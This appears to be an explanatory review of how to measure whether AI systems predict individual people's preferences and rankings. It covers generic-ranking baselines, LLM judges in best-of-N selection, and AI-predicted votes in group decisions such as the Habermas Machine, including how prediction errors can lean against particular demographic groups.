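| Correlation across people | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

All three people like A best and C least, and the AI predicts this, so its ranking is right for each of them and tau is 1. But it can't predict which person likes a given dish more than the other two do. Its prediction for person 2 would have fit person 1 perfectly.

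If the AI instead predicted ratings of 3, 2 and 1 for dish A, 5, 4 and 6 for B, and 7, 8 and 9 for C, the correlation across people would be 1 for every dish, but all three people's predicted rankings would be backwards, with a tau of −1.

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) calculated both correlations for several recent language models on the 17 tasks of the Twin-2K-500 retest. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no higher than random predictions could produce. The correlations within people were medium to large and always well above what random predictions could produce.

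Tau, rho, top-1 accuracy and the overlap measures all compare options within one person, so they tend to overstate an AI's accuracy in the same way. They also overstate the accuracy of the generic prediction. When Ahn and colleagues correlated answers within each participant in the 19 studies, the mean correlation was 0.350 for the twins and 0.415 for the average answer of everyone else.

Studies of rankings could also report a correlation for each option between its place in people's rankings and its predicted place, across everyone who ranked the same list. A generic ranking gives an option the same place for everyone, so it can't score above zero.

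### Taking out the shared part

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* that the average of a user's past ratings and the average of everyone's ratings of an item predicted Amazon ratings with less error than existing methods based on language models. In their benchmark, PerRecBench, the AI therefore ranks two, three or four users by how much each liked the same item, rather than ranking items for one user.

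All the users in a group had bought the item at about the same time, so its quality can't explain why their ratings differ. Tan and colleagues subtracted each user's average rating from their rating of the item to remove differences in how generously users rate. They kept only groups in which these relative ratings were more than 0.6 stars apart, which excludes near-ties. They also used only items that users had rated. Tests that mix chosen items with unchosen ones, like the shopping test above, count the unchosen items as disliked, although the user may never have seen them.

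The 19 language models tested had average taus between 0.02 and 0.18. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, therefore ordered about 59% of pairs correctly. These models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The design is still useful, because a model that ranks products only by their general quality scores zero.

However, it measures how well an AI can tell, for example, which of four people likes the soup most, while an assistant that orders dinner has to know which dish one person likes best. An AI could be good at sorting people by how much they like each item and still misjudge how any one of them ranks the items, as in the reversed example with the dishes.

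Another way to remove part of what people share is to use only pairs for which an obvious rule gives no answer. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) did this in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. "Augmented democracy" is the idea that software agents could express citizens' views on many separate policies. The 267 volunteers made 8,719 pairwise choices among 67 proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro.

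*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) compares six language models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing participants always choose Lula's proposals and right-wing participants always choose Bolsonaro's. The researchers trained the models on half of the participants and tested them on the other half, giving them only demographic facts about each new participant, including political orientation. The best model, LLaMA-2, had an overall accuracy of 76.7%. When left-wing participants had chosen one of Lula's proposals over one that was not in his programme, all six models were right at least 80% of the time, while the bundle rule was right 71% of the time.

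The rule can't rank two proposals from the same programme. The models still ranked 65% to 77% of these pairs correctly, so they had learned something besides party loyalty.

That could simply be which proposals are popular. If nearly everyone prefers cheaper medicines to a new government agency, a model can learn this from the training half and apply it to the test half. It would then beat the bundle rule and do well within one programme without distinguishing between any two participants. To check for this, one could rank the 67 proposals by how often the training participants chose them, and predict that test participants will choose the higher-ranked proposal in every pair. Even a model that beat this ranking would have learned only about groups, since two people with the same demographic facts get the same prediction.

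### When a generic ranking fails

If people's preferences differ enough, a generic ranking is useless, and a prediction based on even a little knowledge of the person will beat it. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, argue that preferences among chatbots differ this much. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two language models' answers. For each of 115 active users, they ranked the models by that user's votes alone and compared this ranking with the one from everyone's votes. The mean rho between the two was 0.04, about what one would expect if users' preferences had nothing in common.

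This figure comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each language model's strength from its wins and losses. Gârbacea and colleagues got a mean rho of 0.43 from the same votes when they used Elo ratings, the system known from chess. They suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences. But no reasonable method could produce a correlation of 0.43 from votes that had nothing to do with the general ranking.

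Noise probably explains much of the difference. The average user asked 59 questions, but the 20 language models form 190 pairs, so a typical user never compared most of them. Each model appeared in only about six of a user's comparisons. A model that a user prefers 60% of the time has a 46% chance of winning no more than three of six votes.

Bradley–Terry handles sparse data badly. If the strengths are fitted by maximum likelihood, a model that wins its only comparison has an infinite estimated strength and can rank above a model that won five out of six. An Elo rating rises by only 16 points after a first win against an equally rated model, so a model with few votes stays near the middle.

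Even the 0.43 probably understates how much users agree. Suppose all users had exactly the same tastes, and the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A win rate estimated from six votes has a standard error of about 20 points, so the correlation between one user's results and the true win rates would be about 0.10/√(0.10² + 0.20²), or 0.45. With a standard deviation of 15 points, it would be 0.60. The real spread may be different, but a correlation near 0.4 can occur without any disagreement between users.

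The published confidence intervals don't settle this. The interval for Bradley–Terry, −0.01 to 0.10, shows only how much the mean would vary with a different sample of users. Noise in each user's ranking biases every correlation towards zero, and adding more users with equally few votes doesn't correct that.

Researchers could estimate the noise by splitting each user's votes into two random halves and ranking the models from each half. If the two rankings agree with each other no better than they agree with the general ranking, there is no sign of a personal ranking. Researchers could also simulate users who all share the general preferences, have them judge the same pairs, and see how low the mean rho falls. Until researchers run such checks, the result can't show how badly a generic ranking would predict a typical user's next vote.

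### Three controls

A study that claims to predict individuals should first compare its predictions with a generic ranking built from other people's rankings of the same options. If the generic ranking included the person being tested, it would be partly based on the answer it is meant to predict. Researchers should also choose the generic ranking to suit the measure, because the single ranking that scores best on top-1 accuracy may not score best on tau or rho.

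Asking a language model for a ranking without telling it about the person is a weaker test. In the household experiment, ValuePilot without value ratings gave everyone the same order and scored at chance level on average overlap. The 40 participants may still have had some preferences in common. For each participant, a ranking based on the other 39 might have done much better, which would have given the complete system a harder baseline to beat.

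Average scores can also hide whom the AI predicts well. A generic ranking works well for people with ordinary tastes, so an AI that stays close to it will score well on average if most people have ordinary tastes. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports errors separately for people with low, middle and high scores on personality traits. In the study, language models filled in a personality questionnaire based on a user's social-media posts. The models did better for people near the middle of each trait, often stayed close to average answers for people at the extremes, and did not consistently improve when they could read the posts. Researchers could similarly group people by how well the generic ranking fits them and report scores for each group.

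Comparing the AI's prediction with one based on demographics alone tests whether the AI captures more than what similar people tend to prefer. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the profiles of 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, including their personal values, and asked 15 questions about attitudes. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for the profile, which the researchers estimated from the human data, but at 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers.

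The typical answer had a correlation of 0.44 with people's own answers. An AI that inferred perfectly what such a profile usually implies would therefore reach about 0.44, and would need other information to do better. Asking the models repeatedly did not provide that information. The variation between repeated answers was only 12% as large as the variation among people that their profiles did not explain.

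The last control is to score each person's ranking against the prediction for somebody else. In the example with two disputed pairs, the tau of an AI that predicts everyone's ranking correctly drops from 1 to 0.8 when its predictions are matched to the wrong people, while the tau of an AI that guesses stays at 0.8. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that this reshuffle doesn't change how well the predictions match the group as a whole. Matching the group doesn't require simulating people. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) got closer to published survey totals by asking language models for the percentages directly than by having them answer as hundreds of respondents.

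Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, applied this control to PRISM, the earlier survey from which the chatbot experiment drew its participants. From each user's choices between replies, they fitted a formula for that user's preferences and tested it on the user's other choices. It predicted them no more accurately than a formula fitted to another user chosen at random. They found the same on a second dataset with more choices per person. For artificial users with built-in differences in taste, a user's own formula was right about 40 percentage points more often than another user's. The method can therefore detect tastes of that kind, though it might miss weaker ones or ones that the formula can't express.

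A similar check in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) also found that using another user's data made almost no difference. Several methods chose the best of 64 candidate texts for a user, and swapping in the other user's data changed the quality of the choice by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The digital twins passed this test. Their predictions explained 4.4% of the variance in people's departures from the average, and this share fell to nearly zero when Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions at random 10,000 times. The predictions therefore contained information about individuals, but they were still less accurate than the average answer. Swapping predictions between people shows whether they contain anything personal, but a comparison with a generic prediction is needed to show whether that information is enough to outweigh the AI's other errors.

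A stricter version swaps predictions only between people of the same age, sex, education and politics. If the score still falls, the AI's predictions reflect something about the person that those demographics don't reveal. When each person ranked a different set of items, as in the chatbot experiment, researchers can instead have the AI rank one participant's conversations using another participant's profile.

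### The right ranking for other reasons

An AI could pass all three tests without understanding why a person ranks the options as they do. For example, when GPT-4o read the participants' conversations, it may have noticed thanks or irritation in their messages. Those cues would help to predict only the ranking of the participant who wrote them, and they wouldn't help to predict how that participant would rank four new chatbots.

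An AI can also get the order right for a reason the person doesn't share. Suppose someone ranks a cycle lane above a car park because the lane is cheaper, and the AI predicts this because the person's profile mentions climate change. Both reasons give the same ranking here, but they would give different rankings if the list included an expensive solar plant.

Suchecki and Florès found signs of such a difference. Personal values accounted for more than half of what the profile could predict in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, but only about a third in people's own answers. When they removed the most influential fact from the profile, the next most influential one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions, so the models could evidently base an answer on whatever related fact was available.

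These patterns in answers don't reveal how a model reasons, and people can't always explain their own preferences either. Researchers can still test rival explanations by adding options for which those explanations predict different positions, such as the solar plant, and asking the person to rank the new list.

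## What happens when the predicted rankings are used

Researchers can also judge a predicted ranking by the decision it leads to. An assistant that orders dinner, for example, needs to order the right dish but doesn't need to know why someone likes it. An AI may choose one option for one person, or its predictions may replace people's votes in a group decision. In both cases, an AI with a higher agreement score than another can still produce a worse decision.

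### Choosing one option

Developers often have a language model write several answers to a prompt and a second model, the judge, pick the best one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much this selection improves the answer. For each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, GPT-5 scored four answers from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with the reference scores included in the data.

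The reference is a stored quality score for each answer, not one person's ranking, so the study can't show how well an AI predicts an individual. The same calculations apply when the reference scores are a person's own ratings.

Landesberg's main measure is the recovery rate, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge captures:

recovery rate = (average value of the AI's choices − average value of random choices) / (average value of the best choices − average value of random choices)

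It is 0% for a judge that does no better than chance and 100% for one that always picks the best answer.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation over all prompts together | 0.47 |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 |
| Mean tau-b within a prompt | 0.26 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% (chance level 25%) |
| Recovery rate | 21.0% |

The first figure could make the judge look more useful than it is, because that correlation pools all the prompts, and some prompts get better answers than others. Suppose two answers to an easy question have reference scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard question have 0.2 and 0.1. A judge that gives them 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 picks the worse answer both times, yet its pooled correlation is 0.96 because it scores both answers to the easy question above both answers to the hard one.

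In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in the judge's scores. Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores before calculating the correlation of 0.27, which leaves only the differences within each prompt that matter for the choice.

The same inflation can occur in studies of people when researchers pool the ratings of many participants. An AI can then raise the correlation by predicting who rates everything generously, which doesn't help it choose for any of them. Tau, rho and top-1 accuracy avoid this problem when researchers calculate them separately for each list and then average the results, as in PRISM-X.

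They are still subject to a second kind of inflation, which comes from easy options. The dataset also contained a deliberately bad answer to every prompt. Including it raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the recovery rate from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at distinguishing the four serious answers. Adding an option nobody likes could similarly inflate the scores in a study of personal rankings.

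In a further test with 500 prompts, Landesberg found a gap between the pooled and within-prompt correlations for all five judges. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a pooled correlation of 0.87, a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery rate of 69%. In a trial with 24 prompts, where all four answers came from the same model and were presumably harder to tell apart, the pooled correlation was 0.70 but the recovery rate was only 2%.

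*Rethinking Personalized Generation* reports a similar shortfall for texts meant for particular users. When general reward models chose among 64 candidate texts, the best model captured no more than 23% of the possible gain, measured by word overlap with a reference text. A personalised ranking model did better on all nine datasets, by 0.010 to 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1. But another user's data worked almost as well as the user's own, so knowledge of the individual probably explains little of this improvement.

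### Ties hide what a judge can tell apart

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of the pairs from the same prompt. The reference scores were tied in only 16% of pairs. When several answers share the top score, the judge has to pick one at random.

A judge that gives two or three good answers the same top score often misses the best one but avoids the worst. This may explain why the recovery rate, at 21%, is higher than the top-1 accuracy, which is 9% of the way from chance to perfect.

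Landesberg then showed the judge two answers together and asked which was better. Over 7,000 pairs, the share of ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the recovery rate for choosing between two answers rose from 21% to 61%. About half the pairs had tied under separate scoring even though their reference scores differed. When comparing these directly, the judge picked the answer with the higher reference score 78.5% of the time, so it could detect many differences that its separate scores had missed.

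In 500 of the 7,000 pairs, an ordinary answer was set against a deliberately bad one, so the overall recovery rates are higher than they would be for similar answers. The improvement also wasn't reliable with four options. When GPT-5 compared every pair among four answers, its recovery rate was 69%, against 80% with separate scores. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, it was 12% against 26%. These tests covered only 40 and 100 prompts. In a larger analysis, where most prompts had comparisons for only some of their pairs, direct comparison did better, by 51% to 21%. A developer would have to test both methods on the actual task, with the number of options the AI will face.

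### How much a mistake costs

Landesberg gives the example of four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Ranking the second answer above the first can lose 0.20 in value, while ranking the fourth above the third can lose at most 0.01. As with the chatbots rated 95, 94, 20 and 10, either swap lowers tau by the same amount, and likewise rho. A top-weighted measure penalises the first swap more, but only because of its position. It would still penalise the top swap more if the values were 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.10, although the bottom swap could then lose far more value.

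Top-1 accuracy also doesn't measure how much value is lost when an AI picks the wrong option. Choosing an option worth 0.70 over a favourite worth 0.90 counts as one miss, and so does choosing an option worth 0.68 over a favourite worth 0.69.

The recovery rate separates such cases. Suppose an AI swaps the first two options and therefore always chooses the second-best.

| Values of the four options | Value of the AI's choice | Average random choice | Recovery rate |
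|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.69, 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.74 | −27% |
| 0.90, 0.89, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 97% |

In the first case, the AI does worse than a random choice, which finds the outstanding option one time in four. In the second case, its mistake hardly matters, although the rankings are the same in both cases.

Like NDCG, the recovery rate requires ratings, and people use rating scales differently. Someone who rates options from 0 to 100 affects the average recovery rate far more than someone who rates everything between 60 and 65. Researchers could stretch everyone's ratings to the same range, but this would treat a weak preference as a strong one.

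### Running an election on predicted rankings

When an AI's predictions stand in for people's votes, a mistake about one person can affect everyone in the group. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) judges a digital representative by whether the group's decision has the same expected value for its members as if the person had taken part. The paper argues that testing how closely the AI copies the person's behaviour is both too strict, because some of what a person says has no effect on the outcome, and too lax, because small differences can build up over several rounds of discussion.

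The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help people with opposing views find common ground. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each participant writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts several group statements. A second model uses each participant's opinion to predict how much they would agree with each draft, and the system turns these predictions into a ranking of the drafts for each participant.

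The system then holds a simulated election using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements two at a time. A statement that beats each of the others by a majority wins. When the developers tested versions of the system with parts removed, they found that the election contributed most to the statements' popularity with participants.

People also vote, but only at the end. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), the system drafts 16 statements, keeps the winner of the simulated election, and repeats this until it has four winners, which the participants then rank. They never see the other 60 drafts, so they can't choose a statement that lost because the AI misjudged their preferences.

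A small example shows how little error this takes. Five people rank four statements. Three of them rank X Y Z W, and two rank Y X Z W, so X beats Y by three votes to two. The table compares the true result with four sets of predictions. The last two columns give the winners under the Schulze method and the Borda count.

| Predictions | Mean tau | Top-1 accuracy | Schulze winner | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
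| All correct | 1 | 100% | X | X |
| X and Y swapped for one person who prefers X | 0.93 | 80% | Y | Y |
| X and Y swapped for one person on each side | 0.87 | 60% | X | X |
| Z and W swapped for everybody | 0.67 | 100% | X | X |
| Favourite right, the rest reversed for everybody | 0 | 100% | X | W |

Swapping two options in one person's predicted ranking changes the winner, even though the mean tau is 0.93. A second swap on the other side lowers the mean tau but restores the right winner, because the two errors cancel. The errors in the fourth row affect all five people's rankings but not the result, because nobody ranks Z or W high enough for their order to matter.

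In the last row, tau is no better than chance, yet the Schulze method still elects X. The Borda count elects W, which all five people actually like least. The predictions put W second for everybody, and five second places earn more points than X's three first and two last places.

### Errors that cancel and errors that lean

In a large group, the direction of the errors matters more than their number. Suppose 60% of a city's residents prefer proposal X to Y, and an AI predicts each resident's preference with 60% accuracy, whichever proposal they prefer. It will predict that 52% prefer X (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). The margin shrinks, but with enough residents X almost always wins.

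Another AI is right about everyone who prefers Y but wrong about a fifth of those who prefer X. Its accuracy is 88%, much higher than the first AI's. But it predicts that only 48% prefer X, so Y wrongly wins, however many people vote.

Random errors have little chance to cancel out in a small group. If the AI in the five-person example had a 90% chance of getting each person's preference between X and Y right, with independent errors, the majority of its predictions would favour Y about 22% of the time.

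Errors are unlikely to be independent when the same model predicts everyone's vote. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied a related case in which several language models vote on questions with a correct answer. In their mathematical model, shared errors keep the error rate of a majority vote above a minimum, however many members are added. When they analysed 174,384 votes by 28 language models, a version of their model that allowed for shared errors predicted the committees' losses better than one that assumed independent errors (R², a measure of fit, was 0.967 against 0.840).

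### Which errors matter depends on the voting rule

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes choosing an AI's answers by a vote among models of individual people. In the paper's simulations with artificial voters, both the choice of voters and the voting rule could substantially affect the outcome. An agreement score calculated before the voting rule is chosen can't show which errors in the predicted rankings will change the result.

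For example, language models tend to write many similar candidates. If ten of 16 statements say almost the same thing, 45 of the 120 pairs compare near-duplicates. An AI that orders those pairs at random and all the others correctly has an expected tau of only 0.63, although its mistakes would at most replace one statement with a near-duplicate. Under instant-runoff voting, Freedman's main voting rule, adding a copy of a candidate doesn't split its support.

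The Schulze method also has this property, but Chooi and colleagues point out that it lets a slight majority choose a statement that insults a minority, even if the other 99 statements are neutral and voters regard them as interchangeable. They propose letting groups block statements in proportion to their size. A group with 30% of the voters, for instance, could block a statement if all its members preferred the same 70% of the alternatives to it.

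One way to achieve this is to have people take turns striking out the statements they like least. Using predicted rankings for this requires the AI to predict which statements each person likes least. Top-weighted measures test this well only when both lists are reversed, so that the least-liked statements come first.

How strongly people prefer one option to another can also change which outcome is best for a group. Suppose the three people who prefer X value it at 0.70 and Y at 0.69, while the other two value Y at 0.90 and X at 0.30. X wins the vote three to two, but Y has a higher average value (0.77, compared with 0.54 for X). The single swap that gave Y the victory would have produced the better outcome by this standard.

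A predecessor of the Habermas Machine added up strengths of preference. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), a model predicted each person's agreement with 16 candidate statements, and the system picked the statement with the highest predicted average. Averaging assumes that one person's 0.90 means the same as another's. Tessler and colleagues call that assumption questionable and warn that participants could gain influence by exaggerating. Rankings prevent such exaggeration, but they treat preferring one statement to another by 0.01 the same as preferring it by 0.60.

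### Accurate totals from inaccurate ballots

In studies of simulated voters, as in PRISM-X, the group's result can look right even when many individual votes are wrong. In *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024), 180 students voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs, choosing from 24 possible projects in Zurich. GPT-4 Turbo then cast 180 votes of its own, with or without a description of one student's preferred districts and types of project. Each ballot named five projects.

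| GPT-4 Turbo's information | Overlap of individual ballots (Jaccard index) | Tau between the collective rankings |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the student | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Description of the student | 0.30 | 0.54 |

An index of 0.30 means that the AI and the student had a little over two of their five projects in common. Two random ballots would average about 0.13, so the description moved the individual score from 6% to 20% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The collective ranking was much closer to the students' own, and a good part of that agreement existed before GPT-4 was given any information about the individual students.

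For comparison, the students also voted in four ways, such as approving any number of projects or distributing ten points. The average tau between pairs of the resulting collective rankings was 0.81.

Some of the AI's errors were clearly systematic. Without descriptions, GPT-4 strongly favoured transport projects. With them, it gave too many votes to each student's own district and favourite type of project, which received just under half of the real students' votes. Reversing the order of the list also changed LLaMA-2's collective ranking, which then had a tau of −0.2 with the original one.

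*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) found an even larger gap between individual and group agreement in Aarau, another Swiss city. The study compared human and AI choices on pairs of projects. Individual ballots agreed 28% on average in a survey before the vote and less than 6% in the vote itself. The winning projects agreed 69.9% on average under voting rules designed to represent different groups of voters proportionally.

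That was 31.6% higher than under the usual rule, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. This is partly because one of the proportional rules tends to fund more projects, which makes agreement easier. When Majumdar and colleagues kept the number of winners equal, the advantage fell to 22.8%. Even so, errors in individual ballots seem to change the outcome less under some rules than under others.

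They also considered what would happen if some people didn't vote. Missing votes can distort the result, just as inaccurate predictions can. AI votes helped more when they replaced the votes of people likely to abstain, such as those with little trust in institutions, than when they replaced the votes of people chosen at random. An AI that scores poorly at predicting individuals' rankings may therefore still bring the collective result closer to what it would have been if everyone had voted.

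As with Doudkin's survey totals, collective results can be predicted without simulating individuals. In *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting*, Zambrano, Contet and colleagues (2025) predicted which projects would be popular in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw. When they asked two language models to pick the best 10% to 50% of the projects, the shortlists were close to random. They did better by using data from an earlier campaign in the same city to predict how many votes each project would get. Their results matched and often surpassed those of Yang and colleagues, without any information about individual voters.

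Predicting the right winner is also weak evidence that the predicted totals are accurate. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports a test on the 2024 US presidential election, using a simulation called ElectionSim. One AI predicted the winner correctly in 47 of the 51 contests and another in 46, but the first AI's predicted vote shares were off by 6.5 percentage points on average and the second's by 3.1. A large error doesn't change the predicted winner where one candidate is far ahead, so the count of correct contests hides most of the difference between the two AIs' errors.

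### Who is misrepresented

Prediction errors can cancel out across the whole electorate but still add up within particular groups. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) gave two language models profiles of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, and asked the models how each respondent had voted for president. The profiles included age, race, gender, education, ideology and interest in politics. The table shows the results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A negative figure means Claude predicted too few Democratic votes.

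| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual votes predicted correctly | 82.2% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| Error in the overall Democratic share, in points | 2.6 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Error for men | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Error for women | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| Error for people with at most a high-school education | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |

The first two rows use one prediction per voter, and the others use the majority of five. This makes little difference because Claude's five predictions agreed for over 99% of voters.

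In 2016, the predicted overall share was almost exactly right because the errors for men and women cancelled out. If the group were 70% men and the errors stayed the same, the predicted Democratic share would be about four points too low. Across the three elections, Claude exaggerated the difference between men's and women's votes about threefold.

Accuracy doesn't show whether an AI's errors favor one candidate. Suppose an AI wrongly predicts the votes of 15 out of 100 men, giving it an accuracy of 85%. If it wrongly predicts eight Republican votes and seven Democratic ones, its Republican total is one vote too high. If the split is 13 to two, the total is 11 votes too high, but the accuracy is the same. With only two candidates, tau doesn't show the difference either.

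The largest error in 2020 was for Native American voters. Claude overestimated their Democratic share by 13.5 points and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B by 13.6, although both models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly overall. The group included only 89 people, so the exact size of the error is uncertain. The errors for men and people with less education are based on data from far more people and recurred in all three elections.

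Asking the same question several times didn't help, because the models mostly repeated their mistakes. Changing the profile sometimes helped. For Claude in 2020, leaving out gender reduced the largest error for a gender group from 10.7 to 6.2 points, and leaving out education reduced the largest error for an education group from 10.9 to 3.9 points. But leaving out race moved Claude's Democratic share for Black voters from within one point of the truth to 18.5 points too low. None of these changes moved accuracy by more than half a point, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one profile to another.

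An instruction not to under-represent voters' racial or ethnic communities raised Claude's error for Native American voters in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points, while accuracy rose from 84.7% to 85.0%.

Tessler and colleagues argue that the Habermas Machine is fair only if its predictions are equally accurate for everyone. They warn that language models may misread people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. The training data can add to the problem. Bakker and colleagues asked participants to rate every statement twice and removed participants whose two ratings agreed poorly, so their model learned only from the more consistent people. Equal accuracy isn't enough, as the example of the 100 men shows, so researchers also have to check whether the errors for each group favour particular options.

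### Letting people correct the predictions

Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings during the discussion so that participants can correct them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where this is already possible. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them, keeps notes on their views, writes opinions on their behalf and ranks candidate statements. The site uses the Schulze method to combine the rankings. Users can edit everything their agent produces, and a weekly email shows them the agent's action that a language model judges most likely to misrepresent them.

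The agents' errors seem to lean in the same direction. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed the user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

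This evidence is about the wording of opinions, not the accuracy of rankings, and only 33 of the opinions came from interviews on the topic. Still, if agents fill gaps in their knowledge with the same default view, they will vote for that view more often than their users would.

When someone adds a new statement, the site puts it in the middle of every existing ranking, where it stays until the agents next update the rankings. The winner can therefore depend partly on a default position that no user or agent chose.

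Corrections would give researchers pairs of predicted and corrected rankings from real use, but only from users who check the predictions. People may also accept a plausible ranking without much thought, so a prediction that a user leaves unchanged is weaker evidence of accuracy than one that matches a ranking the user gave before seeing it.
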